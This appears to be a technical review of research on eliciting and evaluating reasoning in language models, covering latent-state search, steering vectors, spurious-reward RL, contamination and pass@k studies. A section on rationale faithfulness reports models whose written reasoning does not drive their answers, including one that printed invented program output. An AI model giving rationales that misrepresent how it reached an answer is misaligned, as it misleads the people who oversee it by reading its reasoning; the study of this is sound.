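Yu, Shen and colleagues (*GradCuit*, 2026) and Ye, Liang and Shan (*Thinking on the Fly*, 2025) later reran LatentSeek as a baseline for their own methods. Yu's group includes some of LatentSeek's developers. The original tests and the two reruns gave sharply different results for the same model and benchmark.

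| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K (%) | Step-by-step prompt | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Original, boxed | 50.2 | 78.5 |
| Original, JSON | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| Yu's rerun, boxed | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Yu's rerun, JSON | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Ye's rerun, boxed | 76.9 | 53.2 |
| Ye's rerun, JSON | 76.9 (same run) | 83.7 |

The 28-point gain with a boxed answer in the original tests shrinks to one point in Yu's rerun, where the step-by-step prompt works properly. Formatting probably explains much of the difference, because the original boxed run for this model also rewarded responses for following the required format. This model reached 83.4% with a few-shot prompt, almost the same as LatentSeek's best result.

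Across 30 combinations of model, benchmark and answer format, Yu and colleagues found average scores of 57.9% for the step-by-step prompt, 60.8% for LatentSeek and 62.1% for a majority vote. On this evidence, LatentSeek gives a modest gain that voting can match.

#### Search with a perfect judge

*Seek in the Dark* also reports a version that stops only when the model's answer matches the reference answer. It raised average accuracy on MATH-500 from 57.8% to 75.5%. With up to 256 updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 82.8%. Comparing this with the 74.6% listed for GPT-4o is misleading, because GPT-4o had one attempt and no access to the answer. Scores from this version are closer to pass@k than to ordinary accuracy.

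#### What the changed states do

The changed openings are often barely readable. In one response to a problem about two trains, Llama wrote "let'll more understand it down step two" before reaching the correct distance of 230 miles. Its ordinary response got the distance wrong. *Seek in the Dark* suggests, based on such cases, that the best reasoning for a model may differ from human reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that LatentSeek is closer to a search over unusual opening words than to reasoning without words. It adjusts each hidden state separately, so neighbouring words need not fit together. As Yu and colleagues point out, the changed states influence the rest of the response only through the tokens they produce.

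Yu and colleagues' own method, GradCuit, inserts adjustable vectors at a middle layer, where every later token can attend to them. It averaged 64.5% over the same 30 combinations. When they replaced its reward-based updates with random ones, it still averaged 60.6% on three models, about the same as LatentSeek's 60.3%. Part of the benefit evidently comes from trying varied hidden states, even when the changes are random.

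Ye and colleagues use a confidence reward instead of written grades. Their method adds placeholder tokens after the question and adjusts their vectors to make the model's predictions there more certain. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 42.4% to 48.7%. Adding the placeholders without adjusting them raised it to 45.9%, more than half the gain.

### Latent Thinking Optimization

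LatentSeek changes hidden states and judges the resulting text, whereas Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO) judges the hidden states directly without changing them. Du, Dong and Ning (2025) developed LTO for Huginn-3.5B, a model pretrained to reason in hidden states. Huginn starts from random numbers and passes them through the same block of layers 32 times before it produces an answer. Du and colleagues call the result of each pass a thought. Different starting numbers can lead to different thoughts and answers.

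When they compared 100 attempts at the same problem, the thoughts behind right answers were closer together than those behind wrong answers. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the thoughts whether the answer would be right. It scored close to 1 on SVAMP (simple word problems) and about 0.8 on MBPP (short programming tasks). A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the classifier ranks every right attempt above every wrong one.

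These scores are less impressive if they pool attempts at different problems, because a classifier can then do well by recognising which problems are easy. On the harder test of choosing among attempts at the same problem, the classifier raised Huginn's accuracy on SVAMP only from 51.7% to 53.8%. Either Huginn's attempts at a given problem seldom differ in correctness, or the classifier is much worse at telling them apart than its score suggests.

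To choose an attempt, LTO samples several and uses the classifier's estimate r as the reward. It picks one at random and accepts it with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r_max is the highest reward in the group. If the attempt fails this test, LTO picks again. With two attempts scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and β = 0.1, it always accepts the first and accepts the second 5% of the time, so it returns the first in about 95% of cases. A larger β makes the choice less dependent on the classifier, which helps when the classifier is unreliable.

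Du and colleagues also applied LTO to ordinary models, treating the hidden states at successive layers as the thoughts.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | One response | Majority vote | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 12.4 | 20.9 | 25.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.3 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 30.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 |

#### What the classifier needs

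The classifier learns which patterns in the model's hidden states go with correct answers. It trains on five attempts at each training problem, with each attempt labelled right or wrong, so LTO needs reference answers, or tests for programs, just as outcome RL does. LTO is self-rewarding only in the sense that the reward comes from the model's own hidden states.

Du and colleagues' baselines show that the labels matter. Two formulas that score the same hidden states without labels left Huginn's GSM8K accuracy at 33.0% and 32.4%, close to the 32.6% it scored without training. But the labels need not come from the target subject. A classifier trained on commonsense questions also improved results on mathematics, so LTO might help in subjects where reference answers are scarce.

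### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a hidden state to encourage a particular behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues computed one for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They averaged the hidden states at positions associated with backtracking and subtracted the average over all the positions they sampled. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues showed in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) that adding such vectors makes a reasoning model backtrack more often, while subtracting them makes it backtrack less often.

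The same researchers then tested whether steering could make a base model reason like its trained counterpart. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), they built a hybrid of the two:

1. They collected sentences from the reasoning model's solutions and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds recurring patterns in hidden states, to sort them into a small number of categories. Typical categories are planning a step and performing a calculation.
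2. They had the base model read the reasoning model's solutions and marked the tokens it would have predicted differently.
3. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the reasoning model's token more likely when added to the base model's hidden state. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
4. On new problems, a classifier decided where to steer and which category to use.

One MATH-500 problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong without steering. With steering, the hybrid model first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. The steering vectors changed the hidden state at about 12% of the tokens.

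#### The share recovered

The current version of the study measures how much the hybrid closes the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models across nine pairs.

| How the reasoning model was trained | Pairs | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | about 76% | 5–12% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions | 4 | 11% | 12–24% |

In the remaining pair, QwQ-32B was trained in both ways. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's solutions adds new reasoning. The method may also contribute to the low figure for fine-tuned models, because the vectors were trained only on solutions cut off at 2,048 tokens, and these models often write much longer ones.

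The prompts also make the 76% figure less convincing. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, so comparing them is fair, but the reasoning model was also told to reason step by step. A better prompt or opening word might have closed part of the gap without any vectors.

An earlier version of the study gives more detail on what the vectors contribute. On MATH-500, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B from 63.4% to 84.4%, closing 91% of the gap to QwQ-32B, which scored 86.4%. A single general vector, with no categories, reached 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the 21-point gain. Adding randomly chosen categories to that vector raised the score to 77.8%. Applying the right category at the right time therefore added about seven points, while most of the gain came from the general vector, which did not depend on the type of step.

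#### What the hybrid owes to the reasoning model

Every part of the steering depends on the reasoning model. Its hidden states define the categories, its solutions supply the tokens that the vectors learn to reproduce, and its behaviour determines when the vectors are applied. In the earlier version, the steering strength during each new problem also depended partly on which candidate tokens the reasoning model gave the highest probability.

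Like borrowing tokens from an RL model, steering is therefore a diagnostic and does not replace training. The result shows that a small set of additions to the hidden states can make the base model carry out much of the reasoning, relying mostly on its own weights. But the vectors carry information that the base model did not provide, so it remains unclear whether the base model could have found the right moments itself.

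### Looped models

Looped models such as Huginn pass hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, pretrained on 7.7 trillion tokens, match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Looped models learn to reason in their hidden states during pretraining, so this is not elicitation, whereas LatentSeek, LTO and steering try to draw more reasoning out of a model that is already trained.

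## Checking what a reported gain is made of

A model can score higher after training without reasoning any better. The gain may come from a tidier answer format, answers memorized during pretraining, a baseline score that was too low, or luck. An evaluator can check for each of these and also test whether the rationales influence the answers.

### Score answers with and without the required format

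Training usually rewards a correct answer only if it appears in a required wrapper, such as a box or a pair of tags. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore scored responses in three ways. Strict accuracy requires the right answer in the required wrapper, as the training reward did. Lenient accuracy accepts the right answer in any form. The tag rate is the share of responses with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is right.

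| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (%) | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After a short run of outcome RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Untrained, with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which is four problems if the test had 120, as the published confidence intervals imply. On a GSM8K question about DVDs, the model reached the correct answer, 7, before RL but left out the tags. After RL, it did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags.

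The last row of the table comes from an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplied the step categories for the steering vectors in the previous section. It approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

hidden state ≈ b + Σ_f z_f · d_f

Each direction d_f is a feature, z_f is its strength, and b is a constant. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which only 32 could be active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the tokens where it is strongest. Feature numbers are arbitrary and don't match across autoencoders trained on different checkpoints, so Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on hidden states from the base model and all the RL checkpoints to follow each feature through training.

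Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew were most active on arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps, while those that shrank were tied to connecting text and the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps. When Du and colleagues added the growing features to the untrained model's hidden states, that model matched the RL model on all three scores, so short training seems mostly to have taught the model a format.

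The gain was larger after 2,000 further training steps, when lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in the same test. If that test also had 120 problems, the gain is 13 problems, or 10.8 points, with a standard error of about six points. Reasoning therefore probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Du and colleagues also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed under greedy decoding and solved after RL. Before RL, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples and was right on an average of 23.5% of single attempts, so none of these problems is evidence of a new ability.

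### Train a control on a reward with no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. All the questions came from DeepScaleR, but the run that rewarded wrong answers used only those whose majority answer was wrong. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
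| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority-vote reward beats random rewards by less than six points. A 20-point gain with a new self-reward on this model doesn't show that the reward helped unless the study also trained a control on random rewards.

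Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others. But Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the result for Llama seems to depend on the training setup. Testing a second model family is a useful check even without a random-reward control.

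#### How a random reward can help

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a program, filled in the output itself as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Its responses were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random or incorrect rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%, and more than half of the average gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

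A prompt alone can produce much of the same gain. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards favour neither code nor words, so something else must strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. While a token's probability stays within the limits, random pushes up and down cancel out on average. Once it moves outside them, clipping removes the pushes that would move it further away and keeps those that bring it back.

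A token that starts at probability 0.5 can cross either clipping limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so the corrections roughly balance. A token that starts at 0.85 can't cross its upper limit, 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. It can cross only the lower limit, 0.68, where the correction is upward. On average, clipping therefore makes the model's most likely tokens even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy. But accuracy in those runs varied widely with the random seed, and some runs improved a lot by chance, so the comparison is less decisive.

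Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They derive bounds on the clipping bias and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping lowers the model's entropy, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, contrary to Shao and colleagues, and cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept clipping as the explanation and added that such gains need not reflect real improvements in capability. The mechanism is unsettled, but the random control is informative under either explanation.

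### Test on problems the model cannot have seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen models do well on MATH-500 partly because its problems were in their pretraining data. One problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only about the first eight words, ending at "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question from the same words.

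The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Exact completions (%) | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench, a newer collection. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the training text included test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B.

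Contamination matters especially for self-rewards because a remembered answer is likely to win the majority vote and to come with high confidence. Both rewards may therefore look more accurate on MATH-500 than they would on new problems. Much of the evidence for TTRL, Intuitor and related methods comes from Qwen models on that benchmark. The one-shot entropy experiment described earlier is a valuable exception because its model was pretrained without benchmark material.

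#### Results on fresh problems

To get problems that no model had seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Because many answers are long decimals, the reward for an answer a, when the true value is b, gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the true value is 8,586 and the model answers 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75. With this reward, the model improved steadily and did better than the best of 16 samples from the untrained model. Training with random rewards was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

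Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains from random rewards. Their experiment shows that those gains don't carry over to every kind of mathematics, but it changed the type of problem as well as its novelty. The models may have fewer useful habits to amplify in long arithmetic. AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, is a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on it, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

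Yan and colleagues looked inside the model for memorized answers. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, the answers to MATH-500 became easier for it to predict, while the full text, including the questions, became harder. In Llama, both became harder. They traced the effect to layers 18–20, but they counted every problem the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. On some of these, the model had probably only fixed its format. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same problems under correct, wrong and random rewards, and Yan and colleagues suggest that format explains this small gain.

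### Give the starting model a fair test

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took the scores that seven widely shared RL papers reported for their models before RL, and compared them with official or standardised results for the same models. The seven included *Spurious Rewards* and three papers on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the model scored lower after RL than the original model did when tested properly. The likely causes are the prompt format, the code that extracts answers, the sampling temperature and the token limit. LaTRO's comparison with Llama had a similar weakness.

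It is unusually easy to underestimate how well Qwen2.5-Math-7B performs before RL. Wu and colleagues found that adding the official chat template, which the pretrained-only model had not been trained to use, sharply lowered its MATH-500 score. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model back to its greedy score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the *Spurious Rewards* group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards did.

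Worked examples in the prompt are another inexpensive baseline. Du and colleagues tested them on a model before and after RL.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Untrained, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| After RL, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |
| After RL, with examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

RL appears to add 36 points on GSM8K when neither the base model nor the trained model gets examples in its prompt, but it adds only one point when each model uses its better prompt. On MATH-500, examples hurt the trained model so much that giving them to both models would hide its 16-point advantage. The fairest comparison lets each model use its best prompt, chosen on separate questions.

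### Work out how much could be chance

For a model with 20% accuracy on one year's 30 AIME problems, with one sample per problem, the standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 30) = 0.073

or about 7 points. If a trained model then scores 30%, it has solved three more problems, and the standard error of that difference is about 11 points when the two sets of results are independent. MATH-500 is much steadier, with a standard error of about two points at 75% accuracy.

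Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on a 30-problem test, averaging 64 samples per problem reduces the standard error from 7.3 points to 0.9. If it always solves six problems and never solves the other 24, it scores exactly 20% every time, so extra samples don't help. Its score might still differ on another set of 30 problems, with a standard error of about 7 points.

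Comparing the original and trained models problem by problem is more informative than comparing their total scores. Suppose that, with one sample per problem, the trained model solves five AIME problems that the original missed and misses two that the original solved. The score rises by 10 points, but if each of those seven changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a result at least this favourable would occur 23% of the time.

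Picking the best checkpoint by its test score, as in LaTRO's evaluation, inflates the reported result, and much more so on a small test. On AIME with one sample per problem, the best of ten equally good checkpoints could beat their average by up to about 11 points by chance. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids this bias, and repeating the training with several seeds shows how much of a gain depends on one lucky run.

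### Test whether the rationale produces the answer

A gain can pass all of these checks even if the model barely uses the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures this in two ways.

The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) shows how much the model's answer depends on its rationale. They cut the rationale off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave after all T tokens. Then

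CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. Suppose a model gives its answer to the opening glasses problem a probability of 0.9 after the full rationale. If the probability was already 0.9 at the first token and never changed, CIR is 0. If it stayed at 0.1 for the first half and then jumped to 0.9, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

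Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could follow the rationale to an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the rationale and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with outcome RL on 40 logic, algorithm and mathematics tasks, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason.

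A second experiment supports that reading. Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks, but had it answer without a rationale. Direct answering scored about 5 points higher on average than reasoning on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but about 18 points lower on the other tasks.

If a rationale reaches the answer early and the rest is checking, its CIR is low even if the early steps were essential. SR can be high when the rationale merely repeats the question, although the main findings on improving SR held up under a stricter version that removes such repetition. Yu and colleagues used outcome RL on small models and did not test a likelihood reward. Such a reward favours rationales that make the reference answer more probable, so it might encourage the model to depend on its rationales.

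The results matter to anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning. If the rationale has no influence on the answer, a reviewer can find every step sound and still learn nothing about how the model reached its conclusion, since it may have used an unmentioned shortcut or a remembered answer. If the rationale is too vague to lead to an answer, the reviewer cannot check it. Even a detailed rationale can mislead, as when Qwen2.5-Math-7B printed the output of a program that never ran.

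Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise CIR and SR. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, they fine-tuned the model before RL on 64 rationales from a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers. After RL, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, compared with roughly 0.05 and under 0.1 without the fine-tuning. The second way was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which requires no expert rationales. This raised both measures at about the same accuracy, but it did not reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve to begin with.

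## Testing whether training added a new ability

A real gain in accuracy can come entirely from problems that the base model already solved occasionally. To check for this, researchers compare the base and trained models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at large k. If the base model catches up, training mostly elicited existing abilities, but if it stays behind at every k tested, training may have added a new one.

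### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on Llama-3.1-8B, and on versions of each trained with outcome RL. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest. The RL models led on all six mathematics benchmarks at one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

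They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and measured it as training went on.

| Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps of GRPO | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
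| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 3.2 points on new Omni-MATH problems with one attempt per problem and lost 4.4 points with 256 attempts. The pattern has exceptions. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, each solved one to six more MATH-500 problems than the base model with 256 attempts per problem.

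Small groups of samples probably explain part of the loss. Yue and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem, and a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets no correct response in 92% of such groups. Updates from other problems can then eliminate the rare solution before it is ever rewarded. With 32 responses per problem, pass@k at large k improved, though the base model still scored higher. The RL model also scored lower when they raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, so lost variety is not the whole cause.

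By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k at every k, so the test can detect an expansion in ability.

### Do lucky guesses explain it?

At k = 1,024, blind guessing would solve about 64% of AIME problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count a sample only if its rationale is sound as well. With d such samples out of n, their measure is

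CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n−d,k) / C(n,k)

In the earlier example, 2 of 16 samples were right and pass@8 was 0.77. If one of the two was a lucky guess, CoT-pass@8 is 0.50.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each rationale several times. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, which also requires the rationale to be correct, the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva.

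If the judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, this favors the base model, which makes more lucky guesses, so such errors cannot explain the gap. But the judge also had to reject incomplete rationales, and it may have rejected terse solutions from the base model that were essentially right. The clear result also comes from only one pair of models and 60 problems.

Wen and colleagues add a theorem about why outcome RL should favour sound reasoning although it checks only answers. Let a fraction p of rationales be sound, and let sound and unsound ones reach the right answer with probabilities α and β. In a large group, GRPO's average advantage is

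- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound rationales
- −p(α − β)/σ for unsound ones

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to 1.42 and −0.16. Sound reasoning gains whenever α is larger than β. The theorem does not show that RL creates sound reasoning, however, because if p is zero there is nothing to reinforce. It describes elicitation of good rationales, which is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues concluded.

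Guessing also fails to explain why the curves converge on programming problems, where a program must pass every test and is very unlikely to do so by luck. Lucky guesses do inflate the base model's score on AIME 2024 at very large k. But when the researchers removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the base model's correct responses to the hardest of these 18 problems, and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge.

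### Was the training too short?

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that most RL runs end before a model has time to find anything new. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary runs tend to stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for drifting from the starting model grows until it outweighs the reward. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, which resets the penalty to zero.

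*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same approach, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These figures alone do not show whether training added new abilities or drew out existing ones, and some of the puzzle gain may come from learning the required answer tags.

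The case for expansion rests on the large-k tests in *ProRL*. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed at every number of attempts they tried. They also acknowledged that large-k performance fell on other tasks. Training seems more likely to add new ability on puzzles than in competition mathematics, which pretraining text covers heavily. However, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains from longer training shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then levelled off or began to fall.

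### Do tasks with tools behave differently?

Some questions require more than one search. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. They vary k to test whether more attempts help and T to test whether more information helps.

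Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once by fine-tuning on expert search sequences. They then counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five searches each.

| Questions solved, out of 100 | Base | Fine-tuned | RL | Solved by RL but not base | Solved by base but not RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
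| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On questions with dependent searches, the RL model roughly tied with the base model at small k and pulled ahead as k grew, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands ability specifically on tasks that build one search on another. Their counts don't support "specifically", because both dependent and independent searches had five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Pooling the two kinds of question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

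The training method made a clearer difference. The RL model and the fine-tuned model had trained on the same questions, but on dependent searches the RL model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the RL model missed.

Some of the gain over the base model may come from phrasing. An answer counted only if it matched the reference after light clean-up, so a base model that kept writing "the United States" where the reference answer was "American" would fail all 64 times. RL used the same exact-match check as its reward, so it could have taught the model the expected phrasing. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL mostly shifted probability among strategies the base model already used, and that it improved how the model combined the information it found more than what it searched for. Better use of retrieved text could still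 help in practice in ways that resampling the base model does not.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

All these comparisons depend on a token limit, so a model may fail a problem it could solve with more tokens. Yang therefore compared 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. All the starting models were "thinking" models, which already write long rationales. Each model answered every problem eight times.

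The study divides the change in pass@1 into three parts. Reach is the strict count of new knowledge described earlier: the RL model's score on problems where the base model finishes all eight responses and gets every one wrong, minus the base model's score in the reverse cases. On the remaining problems, let f be the share of responses that finish and a the accuracy of the finished ones:

- finishing = (f_RL − f_base) × a_RL
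- reliability = f_base × (a_RL − a_base)

Suppose two models answer 100 problems eight times each. The base model gets 240 of its 800 responses right and the RL model gets 400, so accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. On 20 of the problems, the base model finishes every response and is always wrong, while the RL model gets 16 responses right. The other 80 problems look like this:

| 640 responses to the other 80 problems | Base | RL |
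|---|---|---|
| Finished | 320 (50%) | 480 (75%) |
| Right | 240 (75% of those finished) | 384 (80% of those finished) |

The 16 correct responses add 2 points to overall accuracy. Suppose the base model also gets 8 responses right on problems that the RL model finishes but always gets wrong, which equals 1 point. Reach is then 2 − 1 = 1 point. Finishing is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 on these 80 problems, or 16 points overall. Reliability is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 on the same problems, or 2 points overall, plus the 1 point subtracted from reach, so that the parts sum to the total. The 20-point gain is therefore 16 points of finishing, 3 of reliability and 1 of reach.

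#### What the 20 models gained

Yang used 300 physics problems and MATH-500, and checked the results on a harder physics set and recent contest problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in finishing made up 82% of the total change in finishing and reliability, adding the sizes of both gains and losses. The share was 92% on MATH-500 and 71% on physics.

Giving the base model more tokens closed much of its gap with the RL model. Yang picked problems on which the RL model had finished more often and scored higher than the base model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the RL model scored 68% and the base model 44% at that limit, but the base model scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base model's score rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens, still below the RL model's 65%.

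Sixteen of the RL models had trained under length limits that let their base models finish at least 93% of physics responses. At those limits, the RL models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and only 0.2 from finishing more responses. So RL did more than teach models to stop in time, but it mostly raised the success rate on problems the base model could already solve.

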